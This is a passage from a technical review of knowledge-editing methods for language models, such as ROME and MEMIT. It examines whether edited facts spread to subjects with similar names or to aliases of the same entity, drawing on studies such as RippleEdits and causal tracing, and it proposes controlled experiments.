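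*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how easily a simple linear classifier can identify the current token from a model's internal activations. The token was easiest to identify in the earliest layers and hardest around the middle of the network, then became somewhat easier to identify again before the final layers. So the influence of a name's last token probably weakens between the first layer and the layers that editing methods usually change, but the token doesn't disappear from the representation.

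### Similar keys without similar names

Yan and colleagues studied layer 5 of LLaMA-2, which is closer to the layers researchers edit. They searched about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia text for places where the key was close to a CounterFact subject's key, after removing passages that contained the same subject token. Any remaining match therefore had to come from something other than a shared name.

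The closest match for Michael Jordan was a passage about career assists in basketball that ended at the word "Kobe", the first name of another basketball star, Kobe Bryant. For the BMW Z3, it was a passage about a race, ending in "The Toyota Celica". The match for East China Normal University was a description of a place near the Chinese city of Gongyi, and the match for Pasquale Di Sabatino was a list of churchmen that ended with an Italian name. The match for Emmitt Smith, an American football player, was a list of baseball pitchers.

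The matched passages share almost no words with the subjects' names, so a common surname or ending can't explain these examples. Yan and colleagues explain them with distributional semantics, the idea that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings. The names "Jordan" and "Kobe" both appear in reports of basketball games, so treating them alike would help a network trained to predict the next word.

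However, these examples show only each subject's best match among 80 million candidates, so some close match was likely, and it is easy to find a connection between two subjects after seeing them together. In a fairer test, someone who didn't know the scores would have judged whether the matched passages were more closely related to their subjects than randomly chosen passages were. The search also can't show whether meaning matters more or less than names, because the filter removed the passages in which the names matched.

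Jordan's match scored 3,898.8 and Emmitt Smith's scored 8,469.9, but these scores don't measure how much of an edit would spread. They are only the numerator of p, and the denominator differs from one subject to another. Yan and colleagues also didn't edit Michael Jordan and then ask the model about Kobe Bryant, so an edit's spread from Jordan to Bryant is a prediction.

Another of their experiments tested whether sharing tokens is enough for an edit to spread from one name to another. They shuffled the tokens of a subject's name, for example turning "Slovenia" from "Sloven" + "ia" into "ia" + "Sloven". The shuffled name's normalized overlap with the original was generally below 0.4 and sometimes no higher than that of a random key. After a ROME edit, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2 gave the new answer to only 13% to 20% of questions with a shuffled name. With MEMIT, the figure was about 30%.

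So the number of tokens two names share is a poor measure of their similarity for this purpose. The order of the tokens matters, and which token comes last probably matters too. But a shuffled name doesn't belong to anybody, so we can't tell from the low scores whether an edit would spread to a real person whose name shares some of the tokens.

### Two iPhones

*Beyond the Covariance Trap* (Liu, Si and colleagues, 2026) measures how similar keys are and reports an edit that spread. It studies edits that change several facts about one subject. In Qwen2.5-7B, the keys of different subjects had an average cosine similarity of only 0.04 around layer 8, the last layer edited. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average was 0.11. Keys for the same subject in differently phrased questions were much closer, at about 0.9 in Qwen2.5.

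The keys for "iPhone 11" and "iPhone 16" had a similarity of about 0.5. Liu, Si and colleagues edited the model to state that Elon Musk had released the iPhone 16, then asked it who had released the iPhone 11. After an edit with MEMIT-Merge, a version of MEMIT for editing several facts about one subject, the model answered Tesla, Musk's company. After an edit with RoSE, their own method, it answered Musk.

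A similarity of 0.5 can be enough for an edit to spread. RoSE doesn't whiten the keys, so if two subjects' keys have the same length, the second subject receives a share of the change about equal to the keys' cosine similarity. The iPhone 11 would receive about half of the change meant for the iPhone 16 in each edited layer. If later layers pass this on in proportion, the answer about the iPhone 11 changes when the full edit shifts the log-odds by more than twice the correct answer's original lead. For a typical pair of subjects, with a similarity of 0.04, the shift would have to be more than 25 times that lead.

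MEMIT-Merge whitens the keys and still failed in the same way, so Liu, Si and colleagues argue that the problem isn't specific to their method. The problem barely affected scores on their usual test of specificity, which uses unrelated facts. Qwen2.5 scored 64.3 before editing, 63.8 after MEMIT-Merge and 63.3 after RoSE.

They attribute the similarity between the two phones to both overlapping tokens and related meaning. The example can't separate these causes because the phones share a name, a manufacturer and a purpose. The same is true of the other similar pair they examined, George H. W. Bush and George W. Bush, who share most of their name, an office and a family.

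The release dates also suggest that the edit in the iPhone example spread through the shared name. Qwen2.5 came out in September 2024, the same month as the iPhone 16, so its training data can have contained little about the finished product. Its key for "iPhone 16" probably came from training on earlier iPhones and the pattern of their names. When a model has no separate information about a subject, the name may be all it can use. A test of whether edits follow names or meaning should therefore use subjects that are well covered in the model's training data.

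### Neighbors related by subject matter

The single examples above don't show how often edits spread to related subjects. Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025) measured this in *KnowledgeSmith*, using subjects chosen for their related meanings. They had GPT-4o generate knowledge graphs (networks of concepts connected by relations) for economics, physics, history and biology. Each graph had broad concepts at the top and specific ones at the bottom. They then edited models with AlphaEdit and asked them about the edited concepts and others connected to them.

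In their tests with open-ended questions, GPT-4o classified the failures. Its labels put the rate of "over-spreading", an unintended change to related knowledge, at 35% for editing and 15% for unlearning, a family of methods that aim to remove knowledge from a model. They put the rate of new contradictions between the edited fact and related ones at 30% for editing and 12% for unlearning.

It's hard to tell from these rates how often a single edit spreads. The six failure rates for editing add up to 130%, so the categories must overlap or have different denominators, and *KnowledgeSmith* doesn't say which. The experiments used from one to 10,000 training examples, and accumulated damage may have caused some of the failures in the larger runs. The paper's summary says over-spreading happens mainly at the higher levels of the graph, but its results section says it happens mainly at the lower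 levels.

Choosing neighbors by meaning doesn't rule out an effect of names either, because related concepts often have related names. DNA and RNA are both nucleic acids, and their abbreviations differ by one letter. The Phillips curve and the Laffer curve are both ideas in economics, and an editor that reads the key at the last token would use "curve" for both. A study would have to compare such pairs with equally related concepts that have dissimilar names before it could attribute a high rate of over-spreading to meaning alone.

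### Neighbors chosen for similar wording

Rizwan and colleagues took the opposite approach and chose test prompts by their word overlap with the edited prompt. They report that edits disturbed high-overlap prompts more consistently than low-overlap ones, although both kinds asked about facts unrelated to the edit. This is the most direct published evidence that shared words contribute to the spread.

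If an edit spreads between prompts with overlapping words, that doesn't necessarily show that it follows shared names, because the overlap can be in the words around the name. For example, "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" and "The mother tongue of Michel Rocard is" share most of their words, but the subjects' names share none.

Another experiment by Rizwan and colleagues shows how much such wording can matter. They took groups of three prompts: an original, a paraphrase with the same meaning, and a distractor that shares many words with the original but means something else. In the CounterFact version, the distractor mostly keeps the sentence and changes the entity. A layer passes the test if its representations of the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor:

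d(original, paraphrase) < min{d(original, distractor), d(paraphrase, distractor)}

Here d is the distance between two representations after scaling them to the same length. A model fails this test when its representation of a sentence is closer to that of a sentence about another person in the same words than to that of a reworded sentence about the same person. Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 often failed, especially when Rizwan and colleagues used only the last token of the sentence. Failures became less common in later layers but didn't disappear.

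Models trained to compare meanings scored almost perfectly on the CounterFact version. They did worse on another dataset, in which the distractor changes an attribute or a relation instead of the main object. So training can teach a model to distinguish entities despite shared wording, but the model may still handle other differences in meaning less well.

*Resolving Lexical Bias in Model Editing* (2024) proposes similar training for editors that, like GRACE, store edits separately. These editors can retrieve the wrong edit if a paraphrase of one edited prompt lies closer to another edit. To prevent this, the paper adds a small two-layer network that maps the model's representations to new ones. Training pulls each edit toward its paraphrases and pushes it at least a fixed distance away from irrelevant prompts and other edits. But the paraphrases used in editing tests usually keep the subject's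 name, so an editor could learn to rely on the name and still do well.

### A comparison that would separate the causes

An experiment could vary the two kinds of similarity independently. Suppose an edit changes the maker of Windows 2000 from Microsoft to Google. Office 2000 shares both a maker and part of its name with Windows 2000, while Excel shares only the maker. The Mirage 2000, a fighter jet made by Dassault, shares only part of the name. Dassault's Rafale, another fighter jet, shares neither.

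The numbers below are invented. They show how much the edit might raise the log-probability of "Google" as the maker of each product.

| | Name ends in "2000" | Name doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Made by Microsoft | Office 2000: 5.0 | Excel: 1.0 |
| Made by Dassault | Mirage 2000: 4.0 | Rafale: 0.5 |

The effect of the name is the average difference between the columns:

[(5.0 − 1.0) + (4.0 − 0.5)] / 2 = 3.75

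The effect of shared facts is the average difference between the rows:

[(5.0 − 4.0) + (1.0 − 0.5)] / 2 = 0.75

In this example, the edit would have spread mainly through the name. Under the entity hypothesis, all four numbers would be close to zero. If the spread depended on the model's knowledge of the products and not on their names, the numbers in the top row would be higher than those in the bottom row, with little difference between the columns. A large increase for the Rafale, which serves as a baseline, would suggest that the edit had made "Google" a more likely answer whenever a prompt asks who makes something.

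Using only the probability of "Google" avoids a bias when comparing the rows. The usual measure, Δ, compares the new answer with the old one, but the old answer is Microsoft in one row and Dassault in the other. An edit that makes "Microsoft" less likely would increase Δ only in the top row, which could look like an effect of shared meaning even if the edit changed every product in the same way. Comparing the products' values of p would also avoid this problem.

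A real experiment would need many such groups, each made up of products about equally familiar to the model. It should exclude products whose names contain the correct answer, such as the Honda S2000. It should also distinguish names that share a beginning, such as Windows 2000 and Windows Vista, from names that share an ending, such as Windows 2000 and Office 2000. Finally, the keys should come from the layer that the editor changes, not from GPT-J's first layer, where the result would be predictable.

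No published study appears to include all four kinds of neighbor. CounterFact's neighbors share a fact with the edited subject, so they would all belong in the top row, mostly in the right-hand column. Hu and colleagues listed a few pairs that are alike only in name, but measured them in the first layer. Yan and colleagues measured a later layer but removed the matching names.

### Two people with the same name

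Homonyms, different entities with the same name, would provide an even sharper test. Steve McQueen is the name of both a Hollywood actor born in Indiana and a film director born in London. Suppose someone edits the actor's birthplace in a model to Paris. The director's birthplace should remain London under the entity hypothesis but change to Paris under the string hypothesis, since nothing in the name distinguishes him from the actor.

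The result may depend on where the prompt identifies the man. In "Steve McQueen, the director of *Hunger*, was born in", the description comes after the name. Models of this kind read from left to right, so the key at "McQueen" is the same as it would be if the sentence went on to describe the actor. An edit at that token must therefore make the same change for both men. Later words can still influence the answer, but the layer that holds the edit can't distinguish the two at the point where the editor wrote it. (Whether to blame the editor or the model's own way of recalling facts is a separate question.)

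In "The director Steve McQueen was born in", the description comes before the name, so it can affect the key. Yan and colleagues found that even unrelated text before a name can change its key considerably. If the edit has a strong effect after "the actor" and little or none after "the director", the model can use context to tell the two men apart by the time it produces the key. Equal effects would favor the string hypothesis, provided the unedited model gave the correct birthplace for each man, since otherwise it might know only one Steve McQueen.

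Nobody appears to have published an editing experiment with homonyms. The nearest evidence comes from *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025), which used MEMIT to edit two facts in GPT-J. When both facts concerned the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1, and the first edit succeeded much less often than when the second fact concerned a different subject. The paper attributes this to the key depending only on the subject, which makes the second edit interfere with the first. If the key depends on the subject's name, editing the birthplace of one Steve McQueen and then the other should cause the same interference.

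## Does an edit reach the same entity under a different name?

Unlike a homonym, which two people share, an alias is a second name for one person. If an edit to Montesquieu's mother tongue applies to the person rather than just the name, it should also change the model's answer for Charles-Louis de Secondat, his other name.

Results for aliases and neighbors are each ambiguous on their own. If an edit to Danielle Darrieux changes the answer for Marie Darrieussecq, the cause may be their similar names, or it may be that both are Frenchwomen with careers in the arts. If an edit to Montesquieu doesn't change the answer for Secondat, the edit may be tied to the spelling, or the model may never have connected the two names.

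The two results together narrow the choice:

| Other people with similar names | Aliases with no words in common | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Change | Stay | The edit follows lexical cues |
| Stay | Change | The edit follows the entity |
| Change | Change | The edit is broad, or names and identity both matter |
| Stay | Stay | The edit is tied to one exact name, or is too weak to carry over |

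The first row is strong evidence for lexical cues if the model had already connected the two names before the edit. An edit that spread through shared meaning should reach Secondat before anyone else, because Secondat and Montesquieu are the same person. The second row also needs a control, because an edit that makes "English" more likely for every subject will change the answer for Secondat too. The edit has to raise the probability of "English" more for the alias than for an unrelated name.

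### Rephrased names

Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rephrase each subject's name in ten ways, such as "Republic of Slovenia" for "Slovenia". They tested 400 facts from CounterFact and counted an edit as successful when the new object became the most probable answer.

ROME edits to LLaMA-2 7B succeeded on 100% of the original prompts and 61.0% of the prompts with a rephrased name. They succeeded on 89.8% of the original prompts when 512 tokens of unrelated text came first.

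The result with unrelated text is a baseline. The name is the same, so neither hypothesis predicts a loss, yet the edits still failed about one time in ten. Rephrasing the name lowered the success rate by 39 points, almost four times as much.

However, rewording the question and keeping the name cost nearly as much. The table gives success rates in percent for both changes.

| Model | Editor | Original prompt | Reworded question, same name | Rephrased name |
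|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B | ROME | 100.0 | 63.8 | 61.0 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | MEMIT | 99.3 | 71.9 | 73.3 |
| Mistral 7B | ROME | 99.9 | 69.1 | 71.1 |
| Mistral 7B | MEMIT | 99.7 | 76.8 | 84.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | ROME | 99.6 | 69.4 | 63.2 |
| Qwen2 7B | MEMIT | 99.6 | 75.6 | 75.9 |

In four of the six rows, the edit carried over to a new name slightly more often than to a reworded question that kept the original name. If edits were tied to the written name, they should have carried over to the reworded question clearly more often. These edits seem to be fragile in general, rather than especially sensitive to a change of name.

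This comparison doesn't rule out the string hypothesis, because many of the rephrased names probably contain the original one. "Republic of Slovenia" ends with the edited name, and ROME takes its key from the last token, so both hypotheses predict success for this name. But Yan and colleagues give it as an example of failure, after an edit that moved Slovenia to Antarctica, which counts against both hypotheses. Separate scores for rephrasings with and without the original words would be more informative, but the paper gives only the average.

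In layer 5 of LLaMA-2, rephrasing a name generally lowered its key's normalized overlap with the original key from 1 to less than 0.4, and sometimes to the level of a random key. A success rate of 61% is surprisingly high given so little overlap. In the approximation used earlier, an overlap of 0.4 changes the answer only if the full edit shifts the log-odds by more than 2.5 times the old answer's lead. Many ROME edits are apparently that strong. Such an edit would be just as likely to change the answer for a different person whose key overlapped by 0.4, so an edit can reach an alias without the model treating the two names as one entity.

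ROME's much lower score on shuffled names, 13.0% on LLaMA-2, is weak evidence that edits fail to carry over to aliases. A string such as "ia Sloven" may not name anything, so arguably the edit should not carry over to it.

### Pulling one subject's keys together

The adapter that Yan and colleagues propose has two parts. A projection computes a correction to a key, and a gate decides at each token whether to apply it:

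k̂ = gate(k) × projection(k) + k

If the gate stays closed, the key doesn't change. Training pushes the keys of rephrased and shuffled names toward the edited key k∗, and a second loss term keeps k∗ in place. In early attempts, the adapter tended to make keys longer without turning them toward k∗, so the training objective now divides each key by its length. The adapter is trained only on names that should lead to the new fact, not on the fact itself.

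Yan and colleagues trained it on half of the rephrasings and tested it on both halves. Each cell below shows the score before and after adding the adapter. Locality is their name for specificity.

| Model and editor | Names used in training | New names | New shuffled names | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2, ROME | 61.0 → 88.0 | 62.6 → 75.5 | 13.7 → 28.7 | 96.1 → 94.6 |
| Mistral, ROME | 71.1 → 95.5 | 71.8 → 84.8 | 14.3 → 41.6 | 94.1 → 92.8 |
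| Qwen2, ROME | 63.2 → 81.0 | 62.7 → 75.6 | 18.1 → 65.4 | 95.6 → 91.0 |
| Qwen2, EMMET | 71.5 → 92.9 | 70.5 → 89.2 | 30.0 → 87.1 | 92.5 → 76.4 |

With ROME on LLaMA-2, the gain was 27 points for names used in training and 13 points for new names, so about half of the gain on the training names came from learning those particular names.

The last row shows a different problem. The adapter raised success on new shuffled names to 87.1%, almost as high as on new rephrasings. It hardly distinguished another name for Slovenia from a scrambled version of the old one, which suggests it had learned to recognize the name's tokens. It must also have responded to other things, because locality fell by 16 points and CounterFact's neighbors rarely share tokens with the edited subject. The paper's introduction reports a drop in locality of less than 1.6 points, which is about right for LLaMA-2, but on Qwen2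 the drop ranged from 4 to 16 points.

### Synonyms and descriptions

In *But is it really in Rome* (2022), Jacques Thibodeau reports small tests, mostly on GPT-2, of whether ROME edits a concept or an association with particular tokens. In one test, he edited the model so that cheese came from a cow's "poop" instead of its "milk". The model's answer for "fromage", the French word for cheese, didn't change.

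He first concluded that the edit affected only the token "cheese", but then found that it also affected "cheddar", "feta" and "gouda". The edit to "cheese" lowered the log-probability of "milk" by 8.13 for "cheese" itself, which divides the probability by about 3,400. It also made "milk" less likely for every other cheese he tested. An edit to "cheddar" affected the answer for "cheese" more than the answer for "cheddar", which can in principle happen because one subject's overlap with another can exceed 1.

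"Feta" and "gouda" aren't spelled like "cheese", so similar spelling can't explain why the edit reached them. The edit's failure to reach "fromage" is weak evidence, since GPT-2's training text was mostly English and the model may have learned little about the word. Thibodeau suggests that methods like ROME change whatever is close to the edited key. He also warns that the results are "finicky" and depend heavily on the wording of the edit and the test prompt.

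His other tests replaced a name with a description. After an edit that made Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue English, he asked for the mother tongue of the lead actress in *The Earrings of Madame de...*, meaning Darrieux. The model still answered "French", as it had before the edit. After an edit that made Jeff Bezos's mother tongue French, the model answered "French" whenever the prompt contained his name, but "Spanish" when the prompt called him "the founder of Amazon".

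Neither answer shows that the model had identified the person. It could have guessed "French" from the French-sounding film title. "Spanish" was wrong both before and after the edit, so the model had probably never identified the founder of Amazon as Bezos.

A completion about the Eiffel Tower is more informative. After an edit that moved the tower to Rome, Thibodeau gave the model the prompt "The famous tower in Paris is called the". The model continued, "Eiffel Tower. It's in Rome." It still identified the right tower from the description, and it gave the new location only after the name was in the text. This is a single sample, but it is consistent with the edit taking effect at the name.

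### Aliases in RippleEdits

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) turned both kinds of test into a benchmark in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*. Their dataset, RippleEdits, has about 5,000 edits, each with questions about related facts that should change or stay the same.

One criterion is subject aliasing. For example, if an edit gives the singer Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe, the model should also name Carminowe when asked for a sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson". Another criterion, Compositionality II, uses a question that identifies Prince by a description, such as who the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records are.

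The facts come from Wikidata and form three groups: recent facts, randomly chosen facts and facts about popular subjects. A subject counts as popular if its Wikipedia page was among the 1,000 most viewed in at least one month from 2020 to 2022. Cohen and colleagues tested three editing methods on five models and found that edits often failed to carry over to related facts. Stating the new fact in the prompt worked better overall than changing the model's weights.

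Papers still use the aliasing criterion, including *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* and *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026). *SUIT* (2025), which proposes an editor of the same name, applies the test to 100 single edits to popular subjects. The table gives the results as fractions. "Preservation" measures whether the model still gives other correct answers for the edited relation, such as Prince's real sister Tyka Nelson.

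| Editor | Aliases | Descriptions | Preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| SUIT | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| MEMIT | 0.131 | 0.000 | 0.074 |

With AlphaEdit and SUIT, the new sibling carried over to every alias but to none of the descriptions. MEMIT scored low on aliases, but it scored even lower on preservation, so its alias score doesn't show a special difficulty with names.

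The position of the key may explain this. AlphaEdit writes to the key at the end of the edited name, and the question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain that name. The model has to identify the founder as Prince, and it may do that only after the edited layers. The model may also be unable to answer such two-step questions even without an edit.

The string hypothesis can also explain a perfect alias score on "Prince Roger Nelson", because that alias contains the edited name. RippleEdits also lacks the kind of neighbors CounterFact has. Its questions about facts that should stay the same concern the edited subject, such as who Prince's mother is. A model that answered "Nicholas Carminowe" to every question about a sibling would therefore still get a perfect alias score. The zeros for descriptions are evidence against such a broad edit, since those questions also ask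 for siblings, but they can't replace a test on other people. CounterFact has neighbors but no aliases, so neither dataset alone can distinguish all four outcomes.

### Aliases in diffusion language models

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, applied the same test to masked diffusion models. These models learn to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides, and they produce an answer by revealing hidden tokens step by step instead of writing from left to right. The key at the end of a name can therefore also reflect the words after it. Park and Jo still found that the best place to edit was the feed-forward layers at the last token of the name, early to midway through the network.

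Park and Jo made 100 single edits to popular subjects in two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and two ordinary ones, LLaMA-3 and Qwen2.5. All four models scored 1.00 on aliases, but this score covers only the edits that had first passed a check on the edited fact itself. In Qwen2.5, 99 edits passed, compared with 44 in LLaMA-3. With an adapted form of MEMIT, only 18 passed in LLaDA and 20 in Dream. A correction for answers longer than one token raised those last two counts to 58 and 70, and the alias score stayed at 1.00.

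Park and Jo warn that the scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different subsets. The smallest subset has only 18 edits. If each had one alias test, 18 successes out of 18 are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 15%. The selection probably also raises the scores, because an edit strong enough to pass the first check is more likely to reach an alias. This may explain part of the gap between MEMIT's 1.00 here on LLaMA-3 and its 0.131 in *SUIT*.

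### A name and a picture

If a model accepts images, a question can refer to someone with a picture instead of the name used in the edit. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct When Paired, Wrong When Split*, compared three kinds of question: one with the entity's name and no image, one with an image and a phrase such as "the person in the image", and one with both the name and an image. Edits made with a name and an image together often worked when the question also used both, but the old answer came back when the question used the name alone.

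To find out why, Fu and colleagues ranked neurons by how much they contributed to the answer. In InstructBLIP, the overlap between the top 50 neurons for text questions and the top 50 for image questions was only 0.018 on a scale from 0 to 1. For the top 1,000, it was 0.022. They conclude that the model keeps knowledge about an entity in separate pathways for text and images, so their editor, DECODE, edits the two sets of neurons one after the other. Thibodeau similarly thought that "cheese" and "fromage" would each need an edit.

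The third kind of question includes both the image and the written name. Its neurons overlapped by about 0.93 with those for the image alone, so adding the name made little difference. Removing the image, however, changed almost all of the neurons. The split may therefore depend less on how the question refers to the entity than on whether an image is present, which would be a method effect in Campbell and Fiske's terms.

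### Did the model connect the names beforehand?

An edit's failure to reach an alias is informative only if the unedited model had already connected the two names, and published tests check this only in part. Yan and colleagues kept only facts that the unedited model could complete, but they don't describe checking whether it connected the original name with the rephrased ones. The rephrasings came from GPT-4o mini, which may have learned names that a 7-billion-parameter model hasn't. Thibodeau tried the film description on the unedited model, but the answer was easy to guess. Park and Jo's check confirms that the edit worked under the original name, not that the unedited model had connected the names. Using popular subjects, as RippleEdits allows, makes it more likely that a model has connected the names, but doesn't prove it for any particular pair.

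A better test would start by asking the unedited model about facts that neither name gives away. Montesquieu's mother tongue is a poor choice, since both of his names sound French. His birthplace and the titles of his books would be better. If the model gives the same correct answers under both names, and doesn't give them for other French names, it has probably connected the two names. It could still have learned each fact twice, once under each name, so passing this check doesn't guarantee that the model has a single record for both.

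Testing the edit would then require an alias, a similar name and an unrelated control. The French poet Robert de Montesquiou's surname differs from Montesquieu's by one letter. Charles-Louis Havas, who founded a French news agency, shares a first name with Secondat but is unconnected to Montesquieu. The invented shifts below show how far an edit might move each answer from "French" toward "English".

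| Name in the question | Relation to the edited name | Shift in log-odds, Δ |
|---|---|---|
| Montesquieu | Edited name | 8 |
| Charles-Louis de Secondat | Same person, different name | 2 |
| Robert de Montesquiou | Different person, similar name | 6 |
| Charles-Louis Havas | Different person, different name | 1 |

Subtracting the control's shift from the others leaves 7 for Montesquieu, 1 for Secondat and 5 for Montesquiou. Secondat, the alias, would have received about 14% of the edit's specific effect, and Montesquiou, the man with the similar name, about 71%. If many edits gave this result for names the model had demonstrably connected, it would be strong evidence that the edits follow the wording of names. If the shifts for Secondat and Montesquiou were swapped, the edits would mostly be following the person.

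## Does the spread reveal how the model recalls facts, or how the editor writes them?

Suppose an edit to Montesquieu's mother tongue carried over to Robert de Montesquiou but hardly at all to Charles-Louis de Secondat. It would be tempting to conclude that the model finds facts about people by the way their names are written. The argument for that conclusion has two premises:

1. Edits spread to subjects whose names resemble the edited name.
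2. An edit works through the same lookup that the model uses for ordinary recall.
3. Therefore, the model's ordinary recall depends on lexical cues in the name.

The evidence only partly supports the first premise. The words shared by Rizwan and colleagues' prompts may not be in the name. The overlap between Mayakovsky and Bukovsky comes from a layer that ROME doesn't normally edit, and the two iPhones have much more in common than a name.

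Even if a controlled experiment established the first premise, the second would remain doubtful, because it has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is true of ROME by construction, since the model itself computes the key that the edited matrix responds to. If "Montesquieu" and "Montesquiou" produce similar keys in that layer, the similarity is a fact about the model. But the conclusion needs the strong reading, that the model's answer about Montesquieu depended on that key in that layer before the edit. If the model normally gets the answer from another layer, where it distinguishes the two men, an edit could spread between them even though ordinary recall never confuses them.

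### The editor's share of the spread

Different editors applied to the same facts in GPT-2 XL produced Neighborhood Scores from 5.5 to 75.4. The unedited model was the same each time, so how it recalled those facts can't explain the difference. The algebra leads to the same conclusion, since the editor's rule determines how similarity between the model's keys turns into spread.

If ROME, fine-tuning and MEND all affected the model's answers about Montesquiou more than its answers about an unrelated Frenchman, the likely cause would be the model rather than the editor, since these methods compute their changes in quite different ways. Agreement between ROME and MEMIT would be weaker evidence, because they use nearly the same formula. Average scores can't show such agreement, because two editors may have the same score but disturb different neighbors.

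### Where a fact is found and where an edit works

Meng and colleagues chose which layer ROME edits partly by causal tracing, their experiment in which they disrupt a subject's name and then restore activations. If an edit works by changing the model's own store of a fact, it should work best in the layers where tracing finds that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this for individual facts.

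They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. For each fact and layer, they disrupted the subject's name, restored the feed-forward output of five adjacent layers, and measured what fraction of the correct answer's lost probability returned. In their Space Needle example, disrupting the name lowered the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%, so a restoration that brought it back to 46.2% would score 0.5. They then used ROME to edit the same facts in nine layers, one layer at a time. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability, as a share of the largest possible rise.

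The correlation between the two measures was −0.13 in ROME's default layer for GPT-J and close to zero in most layers. Hase and colleagues also fitted statistical models to see how much of the variation between edits the choice of layer, the tracing result, or both could explain.

| Outcome of the ROME edit | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| New answer on the edited prompt | 94.7% | 1.6% | 94.8% |
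| New answer on paraphrases | 27.9% | 0.1% | 30.3% |
| Neighbors unchanged | 1.1% | 0.3% | 1.5% |

The first row partly reflects a ceiling effect. ROME's average success was above 96% in every layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The paraphrase scores had more room to vary, but tracing still added only 2.4 points.

The last row is the most relevant to bleedover. Its Neighborhood Score differs from CounterFact's and is based on how much the edit changed the new object's probability for the neighbor. Across all the editors and task variants that Hase and colleagues tried, tracing explained at most two additional percentage points of the variation in this score. Whether an edit spread to neighbors was therefore almost unrelated to whether it was made in a layer where tracing had found the fact. But the score stayed at about 0.9 or higher in every layer,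 so there was again little variation to explain, which weakens this evidence.

Hase and colleagues suggest why some edits worked in the "wrong" layer: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an edit that writes a strong "English" in layer 6 can override the "French" that the model adds in layer 18, changing the answer without altering the original lookup.

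They don't conclude that tracing is useless, since it helped reveal the role of the name's last token, where ROME works better than at other tokens. Their experiments vary the layer but not the key, and cover only short English prompts and two models of at most 6 billion parameters. They do rule out inferring that the model kept a fact in a particular place just because an edit worked there.

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested that step more strictly, using truthfulness in Alpaca-7B instead of single facts. An earlier method had selected the 16 of the model's 1,024 attention heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. That method's simple edit improved truthfulness far more when applied to the selected heads than to random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, 16 random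 heads often did as well as the selected ones. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that were each enough on their own, though none of the five had stood out beforehand.

A general tendency such as truthfulness may be easier to influence from anywhere in the network than a fact about Montesquieu. Still, the experiment demonstrates a control that most editing studies lack, an equally well-optimized edit in a place where it should fail if the theory is right.

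### More than one route to a fact

Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) found in *Dynamic Weight Grafting* that models can retrieve a newly learned fact in two places. They fine-tuned four models on invented films with real actors, teaching them, for example, that two actors had appeared together. They then ran each original model and swapped in the fine-tuned weights only while it processed certain tokens.

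Using fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and the last token before the answer restored nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere except those two positions left it close to zero. For some models and sentences, one of the positions was enough. At the last token, the models relied on attention and on feed-forward layers near the end of the network, which could extract the fact even when processing the name had added nothing new.

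ROME and MEMIT write only at the name. If ordinary recall also uses the later route, the spread of a ROME edit shows at most how the earlier route treats similar names. (The films were facts from fine-tuning, and models may retrieve facts from their original training in different proportions.)

The network's design also affects how an edit spreads. Niu (2026), in *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking*, trained small models on an artificial web of facts, edited one fact at a time, and tested whether the answers to two-step questions changed to match. For instance, if an edit gives someone a new employer, the answer about the city where their employer is based should change as well. Some of the models had a shared memory that the network read from several times, and some ran the same layers repeatedly. The table gives the share of two-step answers that changed correctly, as a range over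 five training runs.

| | No shared memory | Shared memory |
|---|---|---|
| Layers run once | 0.00–0.03 | 0.71–0.96 |
| Layers run repeatedly | 0.04–0.30 | 0.78–0.92 |

Niu counted only questions that the model had answered correctly before the edit, and only edits that had succeeded on the edited fact. So all four designs had the relevant knowledge and were edited successfully, yet how far the change spread differed greatly among them. The answers Niu tested should change after an edit, unlike those affected by bleedover, but the same caution applies to both. How far an edit spreads depends partly on whether the network has a separate place that an edit can write to and that later steps will read. Most models in the editing literature resemble the design in the top left cell.

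Niu also found that an edit to the model with both features unintentionally changed about 0.1% of randomly chosen answers but 5% to 50% of answers about facts stored in the same part of the memory. The effect was larger where the internal states overlapped more. The model's vocabulary was about 2,200 whole words, so its names probably couldn't share fragments as "Darrieux" and "Darrieussecq" do. Edits can apparently spread through overlapping states even when names aren't spelled alike.

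*Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* argues from cases like these that researchers easily believe an intervention is well defined because it is fine-grained, but that "granularity is not validity". The essay cites both Hase and colleagues and Wang and Veitch. It also borrows an example from epidemiology, where the question of whether obesity causes death has no definite meaning until someone specifies by what mechanism and over what period a person's weight would change. The essay's author, who contributed to dynamic weight grafting, includes that method among the examples of researchers trusting an intervention because it is more precise than the previous one.

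The phrase "changing what the model holds about Montesquieu" is open to the same objection. ROME's formula gives exactly which weights change and by how much, but we can't tell from it whether the result is a new fact about a man, about a name, or about everyone whose key lies nearby. The essay recommends that people inspect examples to check whether an intervention had the effect its label describes, and tests on neighbors and aliases are such checks.

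### Guessing from names without an edit

Models may well recall facts by lexical cues, even if this argument for that conclusion fails. Researchers can look for such recall without editing the model.

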